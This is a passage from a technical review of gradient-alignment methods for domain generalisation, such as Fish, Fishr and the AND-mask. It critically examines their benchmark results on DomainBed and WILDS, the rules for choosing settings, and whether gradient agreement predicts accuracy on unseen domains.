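| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | CORAL | HGP | Hutchinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one whole training domain, held out | 66.6 | 67.7 | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| held-out data from every training domain | 67.6 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
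| the unseen domain | 68.0 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 68.6 |

Hutchinson clearly outperforms ordinary training only in the first row, and in the second it has no advantage. CORAL, whose penalty needs no derivatives of the loss, outperforms both Hessian methods in the other two rows.

Hemati and colleagues also tested transferability more directly, using an optimiser to widen the gap between the domains' losses by moving the trained classifier's weights within a small ball. On PACS and OfficeHome, the accuracy of HGP and Hutchinson on the unseen domain was robust to this attack, as expected if matching Hessians lowers the transfer measure.

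### Averages or curvature?

Both methods have two penalties, so Hemati and colleagues could switch off one at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unseen domain.

| Data and method | Gradients only | Curvature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, HGP | 69.3 | 53.3 | 69.4 |
| Colored MNIST, Hutchinson | 69.3 | 9.8 | 74.0 |
| PACS with sketches unseen, Hutchinson | 77.0 | 79.4 | 81.4 |

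On Colored MNIST, matching curvature alone with Hutchinson did worse than ordinary training, which scored 14.0%. Hemati and colleagues suspect that the penalty strength, which was tuned for IRM, did not suit Hutchinson. A more basic limitation is that the last layer's Hessian does not depend on the label.

In the two-weight problem, both diagonal entries of a domain's Hessian equal the average of ŷ(1 − ŷ), which depends on how often shape and colour point to the same label. Shape and colour agree in 70% of the examples in one training domain and 65% in the other. The domains' diagonals match equally well whether the model ignores colour or shape. Ignoring shape gives the lower average loss, 0.42 compared with 0.56, so a strong penalty leads to a model that uses only colour. The network trained with only Hutchinson's curvature penalty scored 84.9% in training and 9.8% in the test, which matches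 such a model almost exactly.

HGP's curvature penalty did less badly, probably because its product contains the gradient and therefore the labels.

On PACS, where the domains differ mainly in visual style, aligning only curvature worked better than aligning only gradients. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single unseen domain, with no ordinary-training baseline and no measure of variation between runs.

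### Several training domains at once

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, extended the bound to several training domains that need not share a minimum. Let θ* be a compromise between the domains, at which no small step lowers the loss in all of them. Let r_i be the amount by which domain i's loss at θ* exceeds its own minimum. Up to a constant factor and smaller terms, the transfer measure is at most the largest value, over all pairs of training domains, of

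(r_j − r_i) + √δ · ‖g_j − g_i‖ + ½ · δ · ‖H_j − H_i‖.

This expression gives the relative weight of averages and curvature. With δ = 0.01, a difference between the gradients counts 20 times as much as an equally large difference between the Hessians. If the domains share a minimum, the first two terms vanish there and curvature becomes the leading term. This order fits the results on Colored MNIST, where the best colour weight differs between the domains and the gradient penalty produced most of the improvement. Third and higher derivatives would add terms with higher powers of √δ.

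The unseen domain does not appear in the formula because Chen and colleagues assume that it is a mixture of the training domains. They point out that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution, but that result depends on choosing the Gaussians freely, and the training domains are fixed. A mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons contains no pencil sketches. Similarly, mixing domains in which colour predicts the label correctly 90% and 80% of the time cannot produce a domain in which it does so 10% of the time.

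If the assumption holds, the loss on the unseen domain is a weighted average of the training losses, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. The bound therefore applies only when the unseen domain poses little risk. Chen and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation.

They use the bound to unify the older methods. In their scheme, IRM, IGA, Fish and the AND-mask reduce differences between gradients, while Fishr and CORAL reduce differences between Hessians. Hemati and colleagues had instead said that Fishr matches errors but none of the terms in the Hessian. Hemati and colleagues' classification fits Fishr's behaviour on Colored MNIST better, because Fishr's variances depend on the labels.

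### What exact Hessians add

Chen and colleagues' method, *Closed-Form Moment Alignment* (CMA), also penalises differences in gradients and Hessians, but computes the last layer's Hessian exactly. For an example with features x and class probabilities p, the Hessian contains every entry of diag(p) − ppᵀ multiplied by every entry of xxᵀ. This requires no extra differentiation, but with C classes and d features, the number of entries grows as (Cd)². On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the fast version needed about 75 GB of memory, while a slower version that never stores the full matrix needed less than 14 GB.

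On PACS, a training step with the fast version took about twice as long as an ordinary step, similar to Fishr. A step with Hutchinson took 20 times as long as an ordinary step on PACS and about 150 times as long on Colored MNIST, where Hemati and colleagues had measured a factor of four.

The table shows DomainBed accuracies in per cent for a small vision transformer, with settings chosen on the unseen domain.

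| Data | Ordinary training | CORAL | Fishr | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54.5 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| PACS | 80.2 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 36.5 | 33.6 | 37.3 | 38.4 |

CMA beats ordinary training by 2.3 points on average, but about two thirds of this gain comes from Colored MNIST. Its differences from Fishr are all within the margin of error, so replacing Fishr's variances with exact Hessians and average gradients brought no measurable improvement. Chen and colleagues say they aimed to support the theory rather than outperform existing methods.

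They also trained only a last layer on fixed features, which they had processed so that a single classifier could be optimal in every domain. The bound's second-order term should matter most in this setting. Compared with ordinary training, CMA raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by 1.6 points on Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds), 1.9 on CelebA (portraits) and 0.9 on MultiNLI (pairs of sentences). Fishr raised it by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.7 on MultiNLI but lowered it by 2.6 on CelebA.

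On CelebA, the differences between the Hessians fell sharply when the penalties began at step 4,000, and accuracy on the worst group rose. Chen and colleagues take this as support for matching Hessians, but the gradient penalty began at the same step, so either penalty could have caused the rise.

### Searching for agreement early in training

Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, change neither the loss nor the gradient. They argue that the ordinary loss already has minima that generalise well, and that the early stages of training largely determine which minimum a network reaches. Their method, GGA, therefore searches early on for weights at which the domain gradients agree:

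1. Start from a pretrained network and train it normally for a short time, usually 100 steps.
2. Draw a batch from each domain. Compute the loss and the domain gradients, and record the lowest cosine between any two gradients.
3. Add a small random number to every weight, then compute the loss and the lowest cosine again on the same batches.
4. Keep the new weights if the lowest cosine has risen and the loss has grown by less than 0.1. Otherwise return to the previous weights.
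5. After 250 attempts, take an ordinary gradient step from the weights that remain.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 100 sets of batches, then train normally to the end.

The limit of 0.1 applies to each accepted change, so the loss can rise by more than that in total. The search covers only 2% of the 5,000 training steps, but with three training domains it requires about 75,000 domain gradients, compared with 15,000 for ordinary training.

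The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50.

| Data | Ordinary training | GGA |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| DomainNet | 43.8 | 45.2 |

Ballas and Diou took most of the comparison figures from other papers, and these figures vary. In their detailed results, ordinary training scores 67.6% on OfficeHome, which would reduce GGA's gain there to 0.9 points.

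They also added GGA to 17 other methods on the four benchmarks other than DomainNet. Average accuracy rose for 15 of them, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, including 0.3 for the AND-mask and 1.0 for Fish. It fell by 2.1 points for IRM and 0.2 for SAGM, which combines gradient matching with a search for flat minima. No combination reached the 71.6% that GGA averaged alone, even though many of these methods beat ordinary training on their own. Part of GGA's lead may therefore come from its training settings rather than the search.

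Ballas and Diou do not report the simple control of accepting the random changes without checking the cosine, so the gains could also come from adding noise to the weights. They do show that the search changes the gradients on VLCS, where the cosines rose during the search and stayed higher afterwards than in ordinary training.

On Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, GGA scored 11.5% and ordinary training scored 9.9%. Searching for gradient agreement helps little here because colour already predicts the label in the same direction across the training domains.

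### Does the timing matter?

Ballas and Diou also tried the search at different stages of training on PACS, and earlier searches worked better. They suggest that a late search pushes the network out of a good minimum and leaves it too few steps to recover. If so, any late disturbance would hurt, and the test does not show that gradient agreement itself matters more early in training.

The penalty methods Fishr, HGP, Hutchinson and CMA can follow the opposite schedule, with ordinary training first and the penalty later. On Colored MNIST, Hemati and colleagues started the penalties at step 190 of 501, and accuracy with reversed colours rose immediately. Matching can therefore still help after a network has learned a shortcut. Ramé and colleagues' results on OfficeHome are consistent with this, since delaying the penalty with a warm-up period made little difference.

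A penalty stays active until the end of training, whereas GGA returns to ordinary training after its search and can then learn any shortcut that lowers the loss. This difference makes the two schedules hard to compare across methods. A cleaner test would apply the same penalty for the same number of steps early, midway or late in training, then train each network without it for equally long.

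## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

On standard benchmarks, Fishr is slightly more accurate than ordinary training, Fish is about equal to it, and the AND-mask and SAND-mask are worse. Most of the evidence comes from papers published in 2021 and 2022 that used DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets. The ranking depends on how researchers choose each method's settings and how much weight they give to one dataset, Colored MNIST.

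### How DomainBed compares methods

A method's accuracy on an unseen domain depends heavily on the network and on settings such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed DomainBed to control for both. They reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that, with these controls, no existing method was significantly better than carefully tuned ordinary training.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Images | Classes |
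|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | how well colour predicts the label | 3 | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digits, from 0 to 75 degrees | 6 | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | source of the photographs | 4 | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 4 | 9,991 | 7 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 4 | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 4 | 24,788 | 10 |
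| DomainNet | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 6 | 586,575 | 345 |

Each domain serves once as the unseen domain, which makes 31 cases. For each case, researchers draw 20 random combinations of settings and train a network with each for 5,000 steps. They repeat the whole search twice with new random numbers, so a full evaluation of one method requires training 1,860 networks.

### Three ways to choose the settings

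Each search produces 20 networks, and researchers need a rule for picking one. *Training-domain selection* holds back 20% of the data from each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on it. *Test-domain selection* uses 20% of the data from the unseen test domain instead. To limit the advantage this gives, DomainBed allows only one evaluation on the test domain per combination of settings, at the end of training, so researchers can't stop a run when its test-domain accuracy peaks.

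The model-selection rule can matter more than the training method. On Terra Incognita, ordinary training scores 46.1% with training-domain selection and 53.0% with test-domain selection, a difference of 6.9 points. None of the four gradient methods improves on ordinary training by nearly that much on any of the five datasets of real images.

Test-domain selection particularly helps methods with an adjustable penalty. Ramé and colleagues explain that if a correlation from the training domains also holds in the unseen domain, test-domain selection will pick a small λ, and Fishr will behave like ordinary training. If the correlation is harmful there, it will pick a large λ. Training-domain selection can't distinguish these cases, because networks with equal accuracy on the training domains can behave very differently elsewhere. It also favours weak penalties, since a strong penalty tends to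 lower training accuracy.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that test-domain selection is more realistic, because hardly anyone would deploy a model without first labelling some examples to check it. But the rule needs a fifth of the test domain, which averages about 500 images in PACS and almost 20,000 in DomainNet. Someone with that many labelled images could also train on them, and these comparisons don't test that option. Test-domain scores therefore show what a method can achieve when someone already knows how much invariance the new domain requires.

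DomainBed's third rule holds back one whole training domain and picks the settings that work best on it. This comes closest to the real task, but *SAND-mask* omits it because of the computation it requires. Colored MNIST also has only three domains, so with one unseen and one held back, gradient methods have a single domain to train on and no second gradient to compare.

### Scores with test-domain selection

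The table shows accuracy in per cent from Ramé and colleagues' 2022 comparison. Among the 18 methods they listed, Fishr had the highest average, followed by CORAL, which matches feature covariances instead of gradients.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | AND-mask | SAND-mask | Fish | Fishr | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
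| VLCS | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 37.9 | 32.2 | 43.4 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Average | 68.7 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 71.0 |

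Fishr averages 2.1 points more than ordinary training, but about three quarters of this lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average lead is 0.6 points, and CORAL does almost as well. Fish's small lead disappears without Colored MNIST.

Although a plain average gives the datasets equal weight, Colored MNIST has this much influence on the order of the methods because they differ by more than ten points there and by less than one on Rotated MNIST. Ramé and colleagues therefore also ranked the methods on each dataset. Fishr's median rank was second, compared with eighth for ordinary training, 12th for the AND-mask and 15th for the SAND-mask. Fishr is often among the better methods, even where its lead is small.

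### How solid is Fishr's lead?

Ramé and colleagues emphasise that Fishr was the only method to beat ordinary training on all five datasets of real images. The evidence is strongest on OfficeHome, where the lead of 1.8 points is more than three times its standard error. The lead is about twice its standard error on DomainNet and less than twice on VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita. With only three repetitions, a difference of two standard errors is weak evidence.

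The claim also depends on the range of values searched. DomainBed limits the number of trials, but a method's inventors choose which values of its settings to try. Ramé and colleagues drew λ from between 10 and 10,000, and also reported results with an upper limit of 100,000. With the higher limit, the overall average barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.7%, and accuracy on PACS rose from 86.9% to 87.5%. But accuracy on Terra Incognita fell from 53.6% to 52.2%, below ordinary training, so Fishr would no longer have won on all five datasets.

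The results in the table also come from different research groups. Ramé and colleagues ran Fishr themselves, but took the results for ordinary training and most other methods from the DomainBed paper, and those for both masks from *SAND-mask*. All the groups followed the same protocol, but small differences in software or hardware could matter when the lead is only 0.6 points.

Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests with a small vision transformer, also with settings chosen on the unseen domain, gave a similar result. Fishr beat ordinary training by an average of 2.1 points across five of the datasets. Almost three quarters of that lead again came from Colored MNIST, and the average lead on the other four was 0.7 points. Fishr's advantage therefore seems to be about as large with a different type of network, and still to come mostly from one dataset.

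### Scores with training-domain selection

Choosing the settings on the training domains removes most of Fishr's lead. The table again shows percentages from Ramé and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.5 | 69.1 | 66.6 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| SAND-mask | 51.8 | 66.7 | 64.6 |
| Fishr | 52.0 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
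| CORAL | 51.5 | 70.1 | 67.5 |

This selection rule cuts Fishr's lead over ordinary training from 2.1 to 0.5 points, but the lead stays at 0.6 on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from Colored MNIST, where the rule tends to select networks that rely on colour.

The gains are clearest on the same two datasets under both rules. Fishr beats ordinary training by 1.3 points on OfficeHome and 0.8 on DomainNet. Any gains on the other datasets are within the noise. CORAL beats ordinary training by 2.2 points on OfficeHome and 0.6 on DomainNet. So if a user has no labelled data from the new domain, these results give no reason to prefer Fishr to CORAL, which needs no per-example gradients.

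Fish needs a separate comparison because Shi and colleagues used different figures for ordinary training. In their 2021 table, Fish averages 67.1% and ordinary training 67.0%. Fish's seven scores add up to only 0.3 points more, so the average difference before rounding is about 0.04 points. Fish gains 1.5 points on DomainNet and 1.1 on OfficeHome but loses 2.1 on Terra Incognita.

Ramé and colleagues list the same Fish scores next to their own figure for ordinary training, 66.6%, which makes a tie look like a gain of half a point. The baseline can also change within one paper. Shi and colleagues report 67.5% for ordinary training on OfficeHome in their main DomainBed table, but 66.5% in a later experiment. Fish scores 68.6% in both, so its apparent gain almost doubles.

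### Does Fish benefit from the domain labels?

That later experiment tests whether Fish needs batches from separate domains. Shi and colleagues ran Fish on randomly grouped data, which keeps the sequence of small steps and the partial move but removes the comparison between domains. The table shows accuracy in per cent. FMoW is a satellite image dataset from WILDS, the second benchmark they used.

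| Data | Ordinary training | Fish, random groups | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| FMoW, worst region | 31.7 | 33.4 | 34.3 |

On OfficeHome, the whole gain depends on the domain labels. On FMoW, random groups give 1.7 points of the 2.6-point gain, although the scores vary by more than a point between repetitions. On PACS, domain labels also matter, but they only bring Fish back to the level of ordinary training.

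Shi and colleagues did not run this control on DomainNet, where Fish has its most consistent advantage. DomainNet is so large that the fixed 5,000 steps, with batches of 32 images per domain, pass through its training images only about twice, compared with about 80 times for PACS. When training is this short, Fish may simply make more progress because each of its rounds contains five small steps. Fish also takes longer to train, because its training time grows in proportion to the number of domains, as Ramé and colleagues point out.

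### The masks and the claims for SAND-mask

The masks score below ordinary training under both selection rules, and much of the gap comes from DomainNet. With training-domain selection, ordinary training scores 40.9% on DomainNet, the AND-mask 37.2% and the SAND-mask 32.1%. These shortfalls make up about half of the AND-mask's total deficit and more than 60% of the SAND-mask's.

Short training probably contributes to the masks' poor results on DomainNet, since masks slow learning and two passes through the images leave little time to catch up. IRM and V-REx, which restrict training through penalties, also do badly on DomainNet, at 33.9% and 33.6%. Longer runs would show whether the masks eventually catch up or converge to worse solutions.

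*SAND-mask* (2021) describes its results much more favourably than its tables justify. The abstract claims a significant improvement on the best previous accuracy for Colored MNIST. But with test-domain selection, the SAND-mask scores 62.3%, the fifth-highest result in the paper's table, behind IRM (67.7%), V-REx (67.0%) and two other methods (63.3% and 63.2%). With training-domain selection, it scores 51.8%, while the best method reaches 56.2%.

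The paper's discussion puts the improvement at about 6% and the gap between the SAND-mask and the AND-mask on this dataset at 15%. The actual gap is 3.7 points with test-domain selection and 0.5 with training-domain selection. The 6% may be a relative improvement, since 62.3 is about 6% higher than 58.6, but no difference in either table would explain the 15%.

According to the discussion, the SAND-mask also matches or beats the AND-mask on the other benchmarks. But on DomainNet it scores more than five points lower under either rule. Its average over all seven datasets is also lower in both tables, so smoothing the mask did not improve it overall.

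### Fish on WILDS

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, collects datasets in which the shift between domains arises in real use. It includes text as well as images, and each dataset has its own metric. Most of the datasets have separate validation domains. For example, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and researchers train on three, choose settings on the fourth and test on the fifth. They can therefore choose settings based on performance at an unseen hospital without using the test data.

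Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of these datasets. In their main table, they compare it with published scores for ordinary training. In their appendix, they use the first version of WILDS and rerun ordinary training themselves. The main table seems to use a later version with different data splits, so the two pairs of columns below are separate comparisons. The numbers after ± are the spread across repeated runs.

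| Data and measure | Fish, main table | Ordinary training, published | Fish, appendix | Ordinary training, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 72.8 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 74.2 ± 0.5 | 58.1 ± 1.7 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 74.7 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 79.5 ± 6.0 | 70.5 ± 12.1 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy (%) | 34.6 | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 34.3 ± 0.6 | 30.9 ± 1.5 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.80 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
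| Amazon, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | 53.3 | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 0.0 | 56.0 ± 0.0 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 22.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 24.2 ± 0.9 | 25.1 ± 0.2 |

The main table shows most of Fish's spreads as zero, but the one for Camelyon17 as 0.07, which is probably a fraction, or 7 percentage points. The table also repeats the rerun's iWildCam score of 25.1, which belongs to the appendix. Comparing that score with Fish's 22.0 would probably mix two versions of the data.

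#### CivilComments

The largest gain is on CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic online comments. The score is the accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each combining a demographic identity with a label, such as non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion. It measures whether the model treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. It does not measure generalisation to unseen domains, because the same groups occur in training.

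Shi and colleagues used the same 16 groups as Fish's domains, so the domain labels contain the answer that the model has to predict. If Fish draws each group equally often, it gives rare groups far more weight than ordinary training does, regardless of gradient agreement. In the main table, Fish beats ordinary training by 16.8 points, and a baseline that only reweights the examples beats it by 10.2 points, scoring 66.2%. Group DRO, which focuses training on the group with the highest loss, is the best other method that uses the groups. It scores 69.1%, which is 3.7 points below Fish. Running Fish with randomly grouped but equally balanced batches would show how much of this lead comes from gradient agreement.

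#### Camelyon17

The Camelyon17 results vary too much for a firm conclusion. The main table shows a gain of 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 3 points based on ten repetitions and spreads of about 7 and 6.4 points. The appendix shows a larger gain of 9 points over a rerun of ordinary training, but the spread of that rerun is 12.1 points.

Fish's score also depends on how much ordinary training comes first. On most of the WILDS datasets, Shi and colleagues trained a network the ordinary way before switching to Fish. On Camelyon17, accuracy was highest, at 79.1%, when they switched after ordinary training on only 10% of the data. It was 64.6% when they switched after 50% of the data, and 63.5% when they started from a fully trained network, which is well below the accuracy of ordinary training alone. The paper reports only test accuracy for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether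 accuracy on the validation hospital would have led to the same choice.

Accuracy at the validation hospital poorly predicts how the methods rank at the test hospital. In the appendix, CORAL and IRM have the highest validation accuracies, 86.3% and 86.2%, but score 59.2% and 60.9% at the test hospital. Fish has the lowest validation accuracy, 82.5%, and the highest test accuracy. Choosing by validation accuracy would select CORAL, which has the lowest test accuracy of these methods. Selection on an unseen domain can therefore also fail if there is only one such domain and it differs from the test domain.

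#### iWildCam

Fish does worst on iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from 324 wildlife cameras, where its macro F1 is nine points below the published result for ordinary training. For each species, F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of animals that the model finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all 186 species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

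In the appendix, Fish has slightly higher overall accuracy than the rerun of ordinary training (63.2% compared with 63.0%) but lower macro F1, so it seems to do better on common species and worse on rare ones. This is possibly because only a few cameras photograph a rare species. A feature that helps to recognise it then appears in few domain gradients, and a method that rewards agreement between cameras may learn it less well. Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

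They instead attribute the poor results of domain-generalisation methods on iWildCam and Amazon to the large number of domains. In Amazon, each of the 7,676 reviewers is a domain. But CORAL beats ordinary training on iWildCam in their own main table, with a score of 32.8, so the number of cameras alone cannot explain why Fish does worse than ordinary training there.

### How much comes from pretraining?

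On all five of DomainBed's real-image datasets, training starts from a ResNet-50 that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The "unseen" domain is therefore unseen only in the second stage of training. With training-domain selection, ordinary training on PACS scores 97.2% when photographs are the unseen domain, compared with 84.7% for paintings, 80.8% for cartoons and 79.3% for sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify anyway, but the network also saw many of them during pretraining.

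The starting network affects scores much more than the training method does. On both PACS and OfficeHome, ordinary training scores more than 20 points higher with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed than with AlexNet in the experiments of Mansilla and colleagues. The gradient methods change these scores by about two points at most. The two sets of experiments used different protocols, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the networks.

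Teterwak, Saito and colleagues studied this question directly in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025). They used newer models that learn from images and text together, and measured how closely such a model matches each test image with the name of its class before any further training. They call this match "alignment", which is unrelated to gradient alignment. It largely determined which images the models classified correctly after training on the source domains. When they split DomainBed's test images by alignment, recent methods did very well on the high-alignment images, but every method they evaluated struggled with the rest.

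The averages for the AND-mask, the SAND-mask, Fish and Fishr combine results on these two kinds of image. Fishr's 0.6-point gain could come from learning features that the training domains share, or from preserving more of what the network learned from ImageNet. Scoring the same trained networks separately on each kind of image would help distinguish these explanations.

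## Does measured gradient alignment predict accuracy on unseen domains?

Training for gradient agreement between domains greatly raises accuracy on one artificial dataset, and perhaps slightly on some collections of real images. But as of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether networks whose gradients agree more across domains are also more accurate on unseen domains. Researchers have tested related gradient measures, but accuracy on the training domains was a better predictor of accuracy on unseen domains.

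### What "predict" can mean

At its weakest, the claim is that alignment correlates with accuracy on unseen domains. Testing this requires measuring both quantities for many trained networks. Researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both quantities, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

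Such a correlation would be of little use if it only repeated what accuracy on held-out data from the training domains already shows. A badly trained network does poorly everywhere, so almost any symptom of bad training will correlate with accuracy on unseen domains. The partial correlation removes this overlap. Write A for alignment, U for accuracy on unseen domains, T for accuracy on the training domains, and r for the correlation between two of them. The partial correlation of A and U is then

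(r_AU − r_AT · r_TU) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_TU²)).

Suppose accuracy on unseen domains has a correlation of 0.5 with gradient alignment and 0.7 with training-domain accuracy. If alignment and training-domain accuracy are uncorrelated, the partial correlation between alignment and unseen-domain accuracy, controlling for training-domain accuracy, is 0.70, and alignment is well worth measuring. If alignment and training-domain accuracy have a correlation of 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.02.

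The AND-mask, Fish and Fishr assume that raising alignment raises accuracy on unseen domains. Testing this requires comparing two groups of networks that differ only in something that changes alignment, and measuring alignment to confirm that it changed. The assumption could be true even if alignment and accuracy were uncorrelated among ordinary networks, for instance if those networks all had about the same alignment.

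### The cosine depends on the stage of training

Gradient agreement is harder to compare between networks than accuracy is. At an exact minimum of the pooled loss, the domain gradients add up to zero, so

Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j = −Σ_i ‖g_i‖².

With two domains, the gradients must then be exactly opposite, so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. With three domains and gradients of equal length, the average cosine is −0.5. All fully converged networks of this kind would get the same score, however well they generalise.

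The cosine can be misleading in the two-weight version of Colored MNIST, where it mainly reflects whether a model has reached the pooled minimum. It is −1 for the ordinary solution, which follows colour, and 1 for the model that uses only shape, but it is also 0.99 for the untrained model. Anything that holds training back from the pooled minimum can raise the cosine.

Noise from small batches has a similar effect. Suppose two domains have the same true gradient, of length s, and each batch adds an independent random vector of typical length n. With many weights, the measured cosine is then about

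s² / (s² + n²).

The measured agreement is 0.5 when s equals n and 0.1 when s has shrunk to a third of n, so it falls as the network learns even though the domains agree perfectly throughout. A fair comparison therefore needs networks that have the same training loss, with gradients computed on batches of the same size.

### Random groups instead of domains

The best causal evidence comes from the version of Fish that Shi and colleagues ran on randomly grouped data. When every batch is a random sample of the pooled data, all batches have the same expected gradient ḡ, so the procedure rewards a large ‖ḡ‖². With two real domains, Fish rewards ‖ḡ‖² − V, where V is the variance of the domain gradients. Both versions take the same small steps and the same partial move, so to this approximation they differ only in that Fish with real domains also penalises V.

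The table shows accuracy in per cent with the published spreads. The last column is an estimate of the standard error of the difference.

| Data | Fish | Fish, random groups | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDSprites, 10 domains | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 34.3 ± 0.6 | 33.4 ± 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| OfficeHome | 68.6 ± 0.9 | 66.5 ± 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 or 1.3 |
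| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 or 0.8 |
| VLCS | 77.6 ± 0.5 | 77.7 ± 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 or 0.6 |

Where two values appear, the smaller applies if the spreads are standard deviations over five trials, and the larger applies if they are standard errors. The tables may use different conventions, since the same OfficeHome score of 68.6 has a spread of 0.4 in the main DomainBed table and 0.9 here.

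On CDSprites, a dataset of coloured shapes, Fish and ordinary training both score 50% when Fish is not given the domain labels. This result is clear, but few real datasets separate the shortcut from the invariant feature as cleanly as CDSprites, where the colours differ in every domain.

The results on real images are much weaker. On FMoW, the difference between Fish with domain labels and Fish with random groups is smaller than its standard error, and the random-group version achieves most of Fish's gain over the published 31.7% for ordinary training. Shi and colleagues got 30.9% when they reran ordinary training, and using that baseline would make the part of the gain that needs no domain labels even larger.

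On PACS, domain labels probably help, since the difference is at least twice its standard error, but they only make up for a loss that the rest of Fish's procedure causes. OfficeHome is the only real dataset where Fish's lead over both random groups and ordinary training is larger than its standard error, and the evidence is moderate at best. The doubt about the right baseline on OfficeHome doesn't affect the comparison between Fish with domain labels and Fish with random groups. If ordinary training scores 67.5%, as in the main table, then random groups lower accuracy there too.

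There is no effect on VLCS, where ordinary training scores 77.5 ± 0.4. Shi and colleagues nevertheless write that random grouping performs worse than Fish on all datasets.

The published inner-product curves cover Fish and ordinary training but not the version with random groups, so the causal argument is incomplete. Random grouping lowered accuracy on CDSprites, but nobody has shown how much it lowered alignment, or that lower alignment caused the loss of accuracy. Regrouping also changes what each batch contains. The DenseNet-121 used on FMoW has batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch. If a batch comes from one domain, this removes some of that domain's peculiarities before any gradient is computed.

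### Does the inner product rise where accuracy does?

Shi and colleagues also tracked the cosine between domain gradients while training on CDSprites with 15 domains and on five of the six WILDS datasets. In every round, they drew one batch from each of several domains and used the same images for Fish and ordinary training. Fish trained on the batches one after another. For ordinary training, they shuffled the images into mixed batches. They computed the average cosine between the gradients of the original single-domain batches before and after each update.

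On CDSprites, the cosine similarity between domain gradients rose during training with Fish but stayed about level under ordinary training. On all six datasets, the cosine similarity after the update was higher with Fish once training had converged.

Fish scored higher than the reruns of ordinary training on four of the six WILDS datasets, the same on Amazon and slightly lower on iWildCam. The curves cover five of these six datasets, so they include at least one where Fish had the higher cosine but not the better score.

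The effect of a single update does not match the gains in accuracy either. A Fish update raised the cosine substantially on only two of the six tracked datasets. It left the cosine about the same on the other four, including CDSprites, where Fish's advantage in accuracy is largest. Ordinary updates often lowered the cosine.

A more serious problem with this comparison is that, in the published procedure, the ordinary network takes every step in full, whereas Fish moves only a fraction ε of the way towards its copy. On WILDS, ε was 0.01 for four datasets, 0.05 for CivilComments and 0.1 for PovertyMap, so in one round Fish's weights moved about 1% to 10% as far as those of the ordinary network. A network that hardly moves keeps roughly the same cosine, and one that has reduced its training loss less may have a higher cosine for that reason alone. Giving both methods the same ε, or comparing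 them at the same training loss, would show how much of the gap remains.

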